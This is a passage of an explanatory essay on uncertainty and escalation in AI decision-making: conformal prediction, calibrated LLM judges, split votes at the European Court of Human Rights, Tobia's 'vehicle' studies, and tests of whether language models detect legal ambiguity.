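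Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together so that the classifier can specialise. If the town's official is very good at judging motor vehicles but poor at judging toys, a small model should concentrate on toys, even if that makes it worse at motor vehicles. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as a view of the park. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach so that the system also chooses what information to send with the case.

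### Conformal prediction, step by step

All these thresholds depend on probabilities that may be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the model against past cases with known labels. It outputs a set of possible labels, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the true one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure, which would work as follows for the park rule.

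1. Collect 99 cases that people have labelled "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" and that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A score near 0 means that the model was confident and right, and a score near 1 means that it was confident and wrong.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. With *n* calibration cases, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
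4. For a new case, work out the score that each label would have if it were correct. Include the label in the output set if its score is no higher than the cutoff.
5. Decide the case if the set holds one label, and escalate it if the set holds both.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. The set then contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the model gives a car 98 per cent for "vehicle", the set is {vehicle} and the model decides the case. If it gives a bicycle 55 per cent for "vehicle" and 45 per cent for "not a vehicle", the set contains both labels and the case goes to the town hall.

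The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its true score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model's sets will often contain both labels, so it will escalate many cases.

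A good model can have the opposite problem. If it is right on at least 90 of the 99 calibration cases, the cutoff is below 0.5, so a label needs a probability above 50 per cent to enter the set. Two labels cannot both meet that requirement, so the model never produces a two-label set. It may produce empty sets instead. Saka fills these with the more likely label, but the user could also escalate them. To get any two-label sets from such a model, the user has to choose a lower error rate, such as 2 per cent.

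### What the guarantee leaves out

The counting argument assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. It can still easily fail, for example if the council amends the rule, electric scooters appear after calibration, or visitors learn which descriptions get past the warden.

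Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over cases and over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate varies from one set to another around 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of about three points. More seriously, the errors may all fall on one kind of case. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for the larger group and never for the smaller one, the overall rate is exactly 90 per cent. A warden could therefore meet its target while misjudging every wheelchair. No method can guarantee the chosen rate for every individual input without further assumptions.

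The average also includes the escalated cases. A set that holds both labels cannot be wrong, so every error is in the cases the model decides. If 600 sets out of 1,000 hold both labels and 100 of the remaining 400 are wrong, the 90 per cent guarantee holds, but the model is wrong in a quarter of its decisions.

Saka's results show the same effect on legal material. The systems predicted from the facts of 1,000 cases whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and referred a case to a human when the prediction set contained both outcomes. An ordinary conformal system set to a 5 per cent error rate decided 29 per cent of cases and was right in only 85.9 per cent of those. Saka, who works for the legal-AI firm JudicialMind, then set a separate threshold for each outcome and directly limited the error rate among decided cases. Accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent, but the system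 decided only 14 per cent of cases. These figures come from a model based on word frequencies, since the language models in the study scored only 200 cases.

The limit was unreliable for the rarer outcome. About one case in ten ended without a violation, and for these the error rate exceeded the limit in 46 per cent of random splits of the data, although the design allowed for 5 per cent. Rare cases are hard to certify because even a model that makes no errors must be tested on 59 cases to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). A platform might wait years to collect that many examples of an unusual kind of post.

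### Guarantees for language-model judges

Several recent methods limit the error rate of language models that judge other models' answers, counting only the cases the judge decides itself. The best known is *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), in which the judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The user chooses a level of agreement with humans, and the method finds a confidence threshold above which the judge reaches that level, with at least 90 per cent probability over the choice of calibration data.

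They find the threshold by starting with a very strict one and loosening it gradually. At each step they calculate the highest plausible disagreement rate from about 500 labelled comparisons, and they stop before it passes the user's limit. They measure confidence by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the results. If a cheap model is not confident enough, the comparison goes to a stronger one, and if the strongest is not confident enough either, the system abstains. "Escalate" in the title therefore means passing the comparison to a larger model, not to a person.

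On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, Jung and colleagues set a target of 85 per cent agreement. Their system decided 63.2 per cent of comparisons and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it gave its answer a probability of at least 85 per cent decided 95.2 per cent of comparisons but met the target in only 0.1 per cent of splits. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that this simpler method never met the target on two other datasets. Jung and colleagues' guarantee also held under a mild violation of its assumptions, when the calibration answers came from different chatbots than the test answers.

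*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler calibration that allows more errors as the judge accepts more cases. With an error limit of 10 per cent, the judge may make no errors in its first 10 accepted calibration cases, one in 20, and two in 30. *SCOPE* also shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, since models often favour an answer because of its position. With the 10 per cent limit, the error rate was between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent.

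*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a second system from the same group. When the judge is unsure whether an answer is factually correct, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. Searching would help if the warden had not read a relevant court ruling, but not if no court had ruled on the question.

### When no single label is correct

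All these guarantees concern agreement with a label, and the researchers prepare their data so that each case has exactly one. Jung and colleagues use the majority vote where they have several annotators. SCOPE leaves out ties. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from two candidate answers to as many as 20, and explicitly assume that humans have a unique best choice. These simplifications are reasonable when people mostly agree, but they remove or hide the indeterminate cases.

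Suppose ten officials consider the bicycle, and six call it a vehicle. The correct label in the calibration data is then "vehicle". A model that is good at predicting majorities might give that label a probability of 99 per cent. This estimate is accurate, the model's conformal set contains only that label, and the probability is above the threshold for deciding without escalation. The model's output contains no sign that four of the ten officials disagreed.

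Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this problem in the diagnosis of skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree. They calibrated a system on voted labels to reach 72 per cent coverage, but its coverage of the experts' individual opinions fell short by 10 points on average. They propose drawing calibration labels in proportion to the experts' opinions, so that the bicycle counts as a vehicle about six times in ten. This weakens the guarantee, because several labels for one case are not exchangeable with a single new one. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the method guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80 per cent when the user asks for 90.

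Jung and colleagues found that their system tended to abstain where people disagreed more. On average, 81.5 per cent of annotators sided with the majority in the cases it left undecided, compared with 90.2 per cent in the cases it decided. Abstention is therefore weak evidence that a case is contested, since most annotators still agreed on the typical undecided case.

The cost threshold has a similar problem. If the rule does not fix an answer, there is no probability *p* that the model's answer is right. One can redefine *p* as the probability of matching what the town hall would decide, and the arithmetic still works. But the model is then predicting a choice the official has not yet made, and a model that predicts it well will never send the case to the person with the authority to choose. When the prediction is uncertain, these methods, like entropy, do not show why, so the town hall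 receives the same flag for the bicycle as for the report of "something with wheels".

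## What human disagreement shows about contested cases

A researcher who needs unclear cases can start with those on which people have disagreed. Courts are a good source because the judges on a bench read the same file, apply the same text and vote. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

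### Split votes in Strasbourg

At the European Court of Human Rights, a committee of three judges handles complaints that fall under well-established case law. Others may go to a chamber of seven, which decides by majority, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears some cases on request. The judges vote on each article of the Convention that the applicant says the state violated, and the judgment records the count in a phrase such as "by nine votes to eight". Xu and colleagues wrote a program to extract these counts from about 11,000 cases.

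The applicants in those cases made 17,604 allegations that a state had violated a particular article. The judges split on about 7 per cent of them. In about 60 per cent of the split chamber votes, one judge disagreed with the other six, a split with an entropy of 0.59 bits.

A lone dissent is hard to interpret, partly because one of the judges may come from the state the applicant is complaining about. Earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that these national judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the Court finds a violation. Some six-to-one votes may therefore result more from who sat on the bench than from ambiguity in the article.

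### Why the judges split

To explain the splits, Xu and colleagues adapted a taxonomy of reasons why people label the same item differently. Their descriptions of most of the reasons suggest whether each one points to an unclear rule, though they do not sort the reasons this way.

| Source of disagreement | Example at the Court | Does it point to an unclear rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative uncertainty | Different readings of the case law would justify different outcomes | Yes |
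| Narrative complexity | A long file describes the facts inconsistently | No, the trouble is in the file |
| Specific legal context | Judges have no agreed test for a "vulnerable" applicant | Often |
| Noise | A judge votes carelessly | No |
| Subjectivity | Judges from different legal traditions weigh values differently | Only if the rule permits both weightings |
| Change over time | The case law shifts between two judgments | Perhaps before the shift, but not after it |

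Normative uncertainty is common at the European Court of Human Rights because the Convention's drafters deliberately kept its wording flexible enough to suit different countries. Xu and colleagues leave missing facts aside because, they say, the Court does not reason about evidence.

They could not measure these sources directly, so they picked four features of a case as stand-ins and compared the average entropy of the votes with and without each one. The averages must exclude unanimous votes, which would have pulled them close to zero. They therefore show how evenly a divided bench split, and not how often a bench divided. In bits, the results were:

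| Feature of the case | What it stood for | Entropy without it | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Court named it a "key case" | Unsettled law | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| The respondent state has a high reputation | Political context | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| The applicant is vulnerable | Social context | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| The Grand Chamber heard it | Judges' differing values | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The figures only partly support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the judges' disagreements have more to do with the applicant's social standing and the respondent state's political situation than with uncertainty in the law. If they are right, many split votes would be poor evidence that a rule is unclear.

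The main problem is the use of key cases as a stand-in for unsettled law. The Court names a few key cases each year, and they often raise new legal issues, so Xu and colleagues expected more disagreement about them but found slightly less. Experts suggested to them that the Court chooses key cases after deciding them and prefers those on which the judges agreed, since a disputed precedent invites more litigation. If so, the label cannot show whether new legal questions cause disagreement.

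The result for vulnerable applicants covers only Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, and it may not be statistically significant. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006, but the test statistic printed beside it (t = −1.89) would normally give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if the effect is real, it may come from the law. The Convention doesn't define vulnerability, and the judges don't explain how they recognise it, so the concept may be open-textured.

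The effect of reputation is small but has much stronger statistical support, and it is harder to attribute to the wording, since the same articles bind every member state. In practice, "high reputation" meant any state outside central and eastern Europe. A list of unclear cases drawn from the closest votes would therefore slightly over-represent complaints against countries such as France or Norway, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with the text.

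### How an older model scored on the split cases

Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the facts which articles the Court would find violated. They built it on LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020, so its scores are a record of that period and no guide to what current models can do. The classifier scored 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones. (The score is an F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms.)

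To measure how difficult each vote was for the model, they compared two probabilities:

difficulty score = log₂ (probability of the true outcome, given the facts) − log₂ (probability of the true outcome, without the facts).

If a model gives a violation a 50 per cent probability before it reads the facts and 80 per cent afterwards, and the Court does find a violation, the score is about 0.68. A higher score means an easier case. The average was 0.77 for unanimous votes and −0.12 for split ones, so on split votes, reading the facts moved the model's predictions slightly away from the Court's decisions on average.

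Split cases were thus harder for the model on average. Among them, however, its difficulty scores were barely related to how evenly the judges had divided (correlation −0.068, p = 0.48). This rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one, because with only 112 split votes in the test set, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 in either direction to be significant. Calculating the score also requires the true outcome, so a warden could not use it to decide whether to escalate a new case.

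### Human calibration

Human calibration compares a model's probabilities with the spread of human judgments, whereas ordinary calibration compares them with how often the model is right. When there are two possible outcomes, one measure is the gap between the model's probability for one outcome and the share of people who chose it. If six out of seven judges (86 per cent) find a violation and the model assigns a violation a probability of 99 per cent, the gap is 13 percentage points.

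Xu and colleagues tried two ways of improving their model's calibration. The first was to train it on the judges' vote shares instead of the majority outcome. The second was temperature scaling, which divided the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence in every answer. In one run the constant was 5.5, which turns a probability of 99 per cent into 70 per cent.

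| Version of the model | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Gap from judges, unanimous votes | Gap from judges, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.8 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Trained on vote shares | 22.3 | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.3 |

Training on vote shares changed little. Temperature scaling almost eliminated the ordinary calibration error, but it moved the model further from the judges overall. It helped on split votes only because it pushed all the probabilities towards the middle, including those for unanimous cases.

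Matching the split among human judges can conflict with matching the official outcome, even for a perfect model. Suppose a court finds a violation by six votes to one in every case it hears. A model that always gives a violation 86 per cent matches the judges' split. But the ordinary measure compares the model with the official outcome, which is a violation every time, so by that measure the model is 14 points underconfident. An organisation that wants its model to recognise contested cases should therefore check human calibration separately, which requires records of how individual people judged each case.

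### Canoes and skateboards

A court's votes reflect everything in a case, whereas Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) studied a single word, "vehicle". Tobia asked 96 American judges, 232 students from three leading law schools and 201 members of the public to classify 25 objects as vehicles or not, including a bus, an electric wheelchair and a pair of crutches. About a third of each group relied on their ordinary understanding of the word, and the others used either a dictionary definition or examples of how writers use it.

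Among those who relied on ordinary understanding, each of the three groups split about evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle and also disagreed substantially about skateboards. Across the whole experiment, judges were somewhat more likely than the public to say yes, but the two groups' answers varied from object to object in very similar ways.

If people disagreed about canoes because some of them lacked knowledge, we would expect judges to disagree less, since they interpret words for a living. Judges disagreed about as much as other people, and Tobia infers that there may be no clear fact about whether the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" includes a canoe. An epistemicist would reply that judges are as ignorant as everyone else of where the boundary lies.

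The split may also depend on how a rule uses the word. In another of Tobia's experiments, 82 people rated whether each of ten objects was "technically" a vehicle and whether it was a "prototypical" one, and the two ratings often differed. Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" may call for the broad, technical sense, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" may call for the narrower one. People who disagree about the word alone might agree about how to apply either rule.

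### Raters who accept both answers

Tobia's participants had to answer yes or no, so the data don't show which of them thought both answers were reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* uses "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a single rater may consider more than one rating correct. This differs from disagreement between raters, but the two look the same when each rater has to choose one answer.

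Suppose that a share *y* of the town's officials would accept only "vehicle" for the bicycle and a share *b* would accept either answer. If the officials who accept both choose "vehicle" with probability *f* when they have to choose, the recorded share of votes for "vehicle" is

*y* + *f* × *b*.

Three towns with 100 officials each could then produce the same record, taking *f* as one half.

| Town | Accept only "vehicle" | Accept only "not a vehicle" | Accept both | Recorded vote |
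|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 to 45 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 to 45 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 to 45 |

In town A, any decision about the bicycle will seem wrong to nearly half the officials. In town C, no official would object to a ban and only ten would object to letting the bicycle in. A warden has much more reason to escalate in town A, but it cannot tell from the votes alone which town it is in. The researchers prove that one can recover the underlying opinions only if the form has an option for every combination of answers that a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

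The problem also affects which language models organisations choose to judge other models' output. In tests on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual validation methods, which make raters pick a single answer, sometimes selected a much worse judge than a method that asked raters for every answer they would accept. In the worst case, the judge they selected performed 31 per cent worse.

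The most striking example involved toxic online comments. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that Mistral Small agreed best with the full set of acceptable answers but came second to last when the researchers ranked models by forced choices. This result depends on an assumption, because the comment data contained only forced choices. The researchers had to guess how often someone who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In one analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the most consistent decisions when they assumed 20 per cent or less, and Mistral Small did when they assumed 30 or 40 per cent.

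### Disagreement about chatbot answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's comparisons of two answers to the same request. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why people disagree in two collections of such comparisons. The researchers built a list of causes from 100 disputed examples in each collection, and three of the researchers then checked the list on 50 more from each. People often disagreed about how long an answer should be or how to lay it out. For some requests, the better answer depended on personal taste. People also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

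Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports from the same research that raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. More than a fifth of all the examples were therefore contested for some other reason. That does not make them indeterminate in the sense that matters for a warden. If nobody has written a rule about answer length, for example, two raters who prefer different lengths are not disagreeing about what a rule means.

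Training data often omits whether people disagreed, because major public datasets either use one rater per example or merge several raters' answers into one label. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, training on merged labels rewards a model equally for a decisive choice whether the raters agreed or not. Such training does not teach the model to treat a contested comparison differently from an easy one.

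### When the inference fails

Inattention alone can make a clear case look contested. About 5 per cent of each of Tobia's groups gave plainly wrong answers, such as that a car is not a vehicle. If each member of a seven-person panel independently made that mistake 5 per cent of the time, the panel would unanimously call a car a vehicle only about 70 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 7). A researcher who treated every split as a sign of an unclear rule would then wrongly count the car as a contested case about 30 per cent of the time.

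Judges presumably take more care than people filling in an online survey. Xu and colleagues know of no evidence of careless voting in Strasbourg, although they cite research that found errors under time pressure at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals and in Israeli magistrates' courts. Bias seems a more likely problem in Strasbourg, given the national judges' record.

Larger groups make mistakes easier to spot, but do not identify them with certainty. In an example from Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves and were asked whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these, 82 said it does, 17 said it was left open, and one said the two statements conflict. The person who saw a conflict probably made a mistake. The 17 seem to have a reason, because they may not take every advance in electronics to be a technological advance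 of the kind described. In a panel of seven, either answer might have come from only one person.

Agreement can be misleading too. Tobia gave some judges a dictionary definition ("a means of carrying or transporting something", or an "agent of transmission") without telling them which word it defined, and nearly all of them said that canoes, bicycles and airplanes fit it. Other judges received examples of usage instead, and nearly all of them excluded the same three objects. A researcher who had consulted only one group would have seen near-unanimity about the canoe and concluded that it was a clear case, even though the agreement came from the method the judges shared.

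The same could happen to ten park officials whose supervisor has always treated bicycles as vehicles. They would all give the same answer, even if each privately thought the opposite answer just as reasonable. If the town has adopted the supervisor's practice and cyclists rely on it, the practice may have settled whether a bicycle is a vehicle, much as a court ruling would. If nobody has ever considered the question, the rule still doesn't settle it, even though the officials agree. Language models trained on similar text may likewise share habits.

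### Separating the causes

Better ways of collecting judgments can distinguish some of these cases. The simplest is to let people accept both answers. In simulations from the study of rating indeterminacy, one rating per item on a form with a "maybe" option was enough to select judge models as well as three ratings per item on a form without it. Raters' random mistakes generally harmed judge selection less than forced choices did in these simulations, because the mistakes affected every candidate's score in much the same way.

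Asking people for their reasons also helps distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion. Someone who counts a canoe as a "vehicle" might explain that it carries people across water, while a person who simply clicked the wrong button has no reason to give. Dissenting judges already explain their reasons in written opinions. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank suggest that AI systems could follow this practice by issuing one decision and recording the views that lost. They caution that explanations do not fully separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, and that no existing method does so reliably.

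Expert panels can help test whether people disagree about a case because of ignorance. If specialists agree about a case that divides the public, the public probably lacked knowledge that the specialists have. If the specialists are just as divided, as Tobia's judges were over the canoe, ignorance is a less likely explanation. To check for bias, a researcher can compare panels with different members, for example by recounting the Strasbourg votes without the national judges.

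None of these checks would detect a habit that everyone on the panel shares. To find one, a researcher would have to vary how the readers approach the rule, as Tobia did when he gave some judges a definition and others a record of usage.

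## Tests of whether language models notice unclear terms

When an American court interprets a statute or a contract, its opinion often states whether the text is ambiguous. Many judges will consider evidence from outside the text, such as a law's legislative history, only if it is. Researchers can also compare a language model's output with the court's finding. If a court has found a phrase ambiguous and a model applies it without noting any ambiguity, the model has arguably failed to detect an unclear term.

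### Eight appeals in the Ninth Circuit

Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, made this comparison for eight cases that the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided between January 2023 and January 2025. Each outcome depended on a disputed text, and the court said explicitly whether that text was ambiguous. Scher turned each dispute into a yes-or-no question and had one model write 100 paraphrases of it. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, answered each paraphrase with a number from 0 (a confident no) to 100 (a confident yes). Scher counted a text as ambiguous for GPT-4 Turbo if the average answer was near the middle of the scale, and as clear if it was near either end.

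A language model chooses each token, or piece of text, from candidates with different probabilities, and the scores are calculated from these probabilities. For each paraphrase, Scher averaged the five most probable numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "100" a probability of 70 per cent and "50" a probability of 30 per cent, the score is 85, although a user would usually see only "100". Scher adapted this method from a reliability study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi. It avoids estimating a model's uncertainty from how much its visible answers vary, which depends partly on a randomness setting called temperature.

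| Case | Disputed text | The court's finding | Model's average | Same finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | "time of authorized attendance" | Ambiguous | 66 | Yes |
| *Gonzales* | "function or duty" | Clear, but other judges disagreed | About 100 | Yes |
| *Leuthauser* | "investigative or law enforcement officer" | Clear | 32 | No |
| *M&T Farms* | "farming activity" | Ambiguous | 98 | No |
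| *Toledo* | "charged with" | Clear | 43 | No |
| *Paulson* | "on the date of the decedent's death" | Clear, but a judge disagreed | Nearly always "yes" | Yes |
| *Scheu* | "abduct" | Clear | 99 | Yes |
| *Trumbull* | "large capacity magazine" | Ambiguous, but a judge disagreed | 100 | No |

GPT-4 Turbo matched the court's majority in four of eight cases, according to Scher's abstract and table, though two other passages in the article give the figure as five. A model that called every text clear would have matched five. Eight cases are too few to tell these results apart, since four matches out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 84 per cent.

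One of the four matches also means rather little, because the court and the model both treated the text as clear but read it in opposite ways. The statute in *Paulson* makes people liable for unpaid estate tax if they receive estate property, or have it on the date of the owner's death. The court held that the date limits only "have", while the model's answers applied it to "receive" as well.

### What an average can hide

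In *Buero*, Amazon workers in Oregon wanted pay for the time they spent in security queues. State law required pay for "time of authorized attendance", which could mean any time a worker is allowed on the premises, or only time spent waiting for a task. The court found the phrase ambiguous. The model's scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, and small changes in the wording of the question moved it from a confident no to a confident yes. Its average of 66 seems consistent with the court's finding, but the average would be the same if the model had answered 66 every time, and only that pattern would resemble steady doubt about the statute.

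Scher argues that people would have given a smooth spread of answers, but that is a guess about these questions, and people who firmly disagree with each other would also cluster at the two ends. Here, though, a single model gave conflicting answers because of wording that should not have mattered. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question slightly, and averaging the answers does not separate this effect from doubt about the law.

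*Gonzales* produced the opposite result. The case concerned whether a Secretary of Homeland Security could ratify a rule issued by an improperly appointed predecessor. The answer depended on whether "function or duty" covered only duties that a statute expressly forbids an official to delegate. The majority thought it clearly did, while a concurring judge and a dissenting judge found the phrase ambiguous. The model's scores were almost all 100, and the lowest was 99.79.

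The model gave firm answers in all three cases where Scher's table records judges disagreeing about ambiguity. Its middling averages all came from the other five cases, so in this small sample they did not predict where the judges would disagree.

A serious problem with inferring ambiguity this way is that Scher never asked the model whether a text was ambiguous. The test measures how firmly the model leaned towards one answer, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could notice a dispute. A lawyer can be certain that "function or duty" has the narrow meaning and still predict that the judges will split over it. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo might have listed both readings in *Gonzales* if asked.

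The model also had less information than the judges did. For *Toledo*, Scher asked it whether "charged with" in an extradition treaty includes non-formal charges, but did not supply the treaty. The court had relied on the treaty's other provisions and on similar treaties. Without that context, an average of 43 may have been a reasonable response, even though the court found the phrase clear.

### A loan that could not be repaid early

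Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, had already tried a similar test on a well-known contract case. A group of lawyers and investors borrowed $56 million from an insurance company for 15 years at 12.25 per cent interest. The contract said that for the first twelve years they "shall not have the right to prepay". When interest rates fell, they wanted to repay the loan with cheaper money. They pointed to another clause, which set a 10 per cent prepayment charge if they defaulted and the lender demanded its money early, as a sign that prepayment was possible. In 1988 Judge Kozinski found the ban perfectly clear. He nevertheless sent the case back to the lower court, because he read a California precedent as requiring judges to consider outside evidence of what the parties had meant. (Scher describes the court as having found the loan agreement ambiguous, which is not what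 the opinion says about its wording.)

Arbel and Hoffman gave the loan document to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, and asked each model many times to score the borrowers' reading from 0 (wrong) to 100 (correct). The mean score was about 41. Llama-2, the weakest of the three, was the most open to the borrowers' reading. They suggest that the dominant reading rules out a finding of ambiguity, but add that some of the probability fell on readings that allow prepayment.

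A mean of 41 could equally support the opposite conclusion, since Scher treated an average of 43 in *Toledo* as a finding of ambiguity. Neither number is decisive, because the legal question is whether the text can reasonably bear a second reading, and a reading can be reasonable without being the most likely one. Arbel and Hoffman recognise this, saying that whether a reading with a 20 per cent probability is legally reasonable could depend, for example, on whether it is the normal reading in a community to which the parties belong. The article also describes the models' task in two ways. The main text says that they estimated how likely it was that the parties intended to allow prepayment, but the caption to the results says that they judged whether the language was reasonably susceptible of that reading. The difference matters because a careful reader of the contract could give a low score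 on the first question and a high one on the second.

In another of Arbel and Hoffman's tests, the models' answers were less certain than a court's ruling. Duke Ellington's 1961 royalty contract with a record company mentioned "any other affiliate", and New York's highest court held that this unambiguously meant companies that were affiliates at the time. Arbel and Hoffman put the question to the three models in 20 ways, ten times each, and the most common answer also included later affiliates. They recommend using such results to check a judge's overconfidence, not to decide cases.

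Judges may well need a test of whether they notice unclear terms. Arbel and Hoffman describe an experiment by Lawrence Solan and colleagues in which judges and laypeople interpreted contracts and then estimated how many others would agree with them. Both groups overestimated the agreement, and judges overestimated it even among other judges. In a Florida divorce case, $1.5 million depended on whether "a Petition" meant the first divorce petition or the last, and each spouse thought the phrase clearly favoured their own side. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whom Scher cites, has written that judges also differ in how clear a text must be before they call it unambiguous. A court's finding that a term is clear or unclear is therefore an imperfect standard for testing a model, since another panel might have found differently.

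### Have newer models improved?

All of these tests used models that are now several generations old. In the American Arbitration Association interview *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman recalled that the two scholars did the work "so many generations ago".

*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) summarises recent experiments that tested later models on legal interpretation. In one prompt format, a contractor's insurance covers "landscaping", and the model must say whether that includes installing a trampoline in a garden. The leading commercial models were less sensitive to the framing of the question than smaller models, and their answers correlated to some extent with human judgments. They still sometimes gave implausible answers when they had to say yes or no. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the experimental results of those who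 favour using language models in court "brittle and frequently arbitrary".

Greater stability would remove swings like those in *Buero*, but it would not help in cases like *Gonzales*, where the model's answers were already perfectly stable. No published study appears to have repeated Scher's comparison with a leading model from 2026, so it is unclear whether current models would better match courts' findings of ambiguity.

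### Marking vague words in a regulation

Another test is to give a model a text and ask it to mark the unclear terms, without mentioning any case. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton et al., 2025) did this with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The paper used "open-texture" broadly, to cover terms that are vague, ambiguous, under-specified or abstract. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 marked such terms, and 12 people then assessed the models' output. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.84 and Llama-2 had 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried four other models with six different prompts, to see how much the results depended on the choice of model and prompt.

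The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 Turbo could replace or supplement human annotators for this task, but its annotators often disagreed with each other about which terms were open-textured. This makes the score of 0.84 hard to interpret, because it depends partly on who the annotators were. Reviewing a model's list is also easier than making one from scratch, and may have led the annotators to accept terms they would not have marked themselves.

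Earlier evidence on this point was more encouraging. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, a previous study by Guitton and colleagues, 26 people marked open-textured words in legal text, and pairs of them agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) When the task was only to flag which clauses contained an open-textured term, four annotators gave similar results to a much larger group. People may find it easier to agree that a clause contains a vague term than to agree on exactly which words are vague.

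### Vague words and unclear cases

A model that marked "vehicle" as vague in the park rule would be right, but this would not help the warden much, because most things that come through the gate are cars or people on foot, and neither raises any doubt. Nearly every rule contains some vague word, so if the warden escalated every case under such a rule, the town hall would have to decide almost everything.

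A case can also be unclear when no word in the rule looks vague. In December 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi could bet on whether the announcer at an American football game would say the word "turf". Anyone looking for vague terms would probably have passed over that word. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes how the odds on "yes" surged after the announcer said that a player "turfs him". The rule's author had probably never considered whether the verb counts as saying the word.

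The *Trumbull* case in Scher's study shows how easily a test can confuse an unclear phrase with an unclear case. The court found "large capacity magazine" ambiguous because "large" is a matter of degree. But the defendant's pistol held 17 rounds, and the agency responsible for the rule had set the limit at 15. When Scher asked the model about this pistol, it gave a score of 100 every time. Scher counts this as a disagreement, although the court and the model could both have been right, since the court was assessing the phrase and the model was assessing its application to this pistol.

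Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the difference directly. They wrote 20 possible university policies on speech about harm or violence, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to a policy modelled on the legal test for incitement. They then asked American adults to apply the policies to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. For each controversy, the researchers calculated a disagreement score,

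*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*),

where *x* is the average judgment on a scale from 0 (the policy prohibits this) to 1 (the policy permits it). If the average is 0.8, the score is 0.64. It is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly balanced, much like entropy. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all the controversies.

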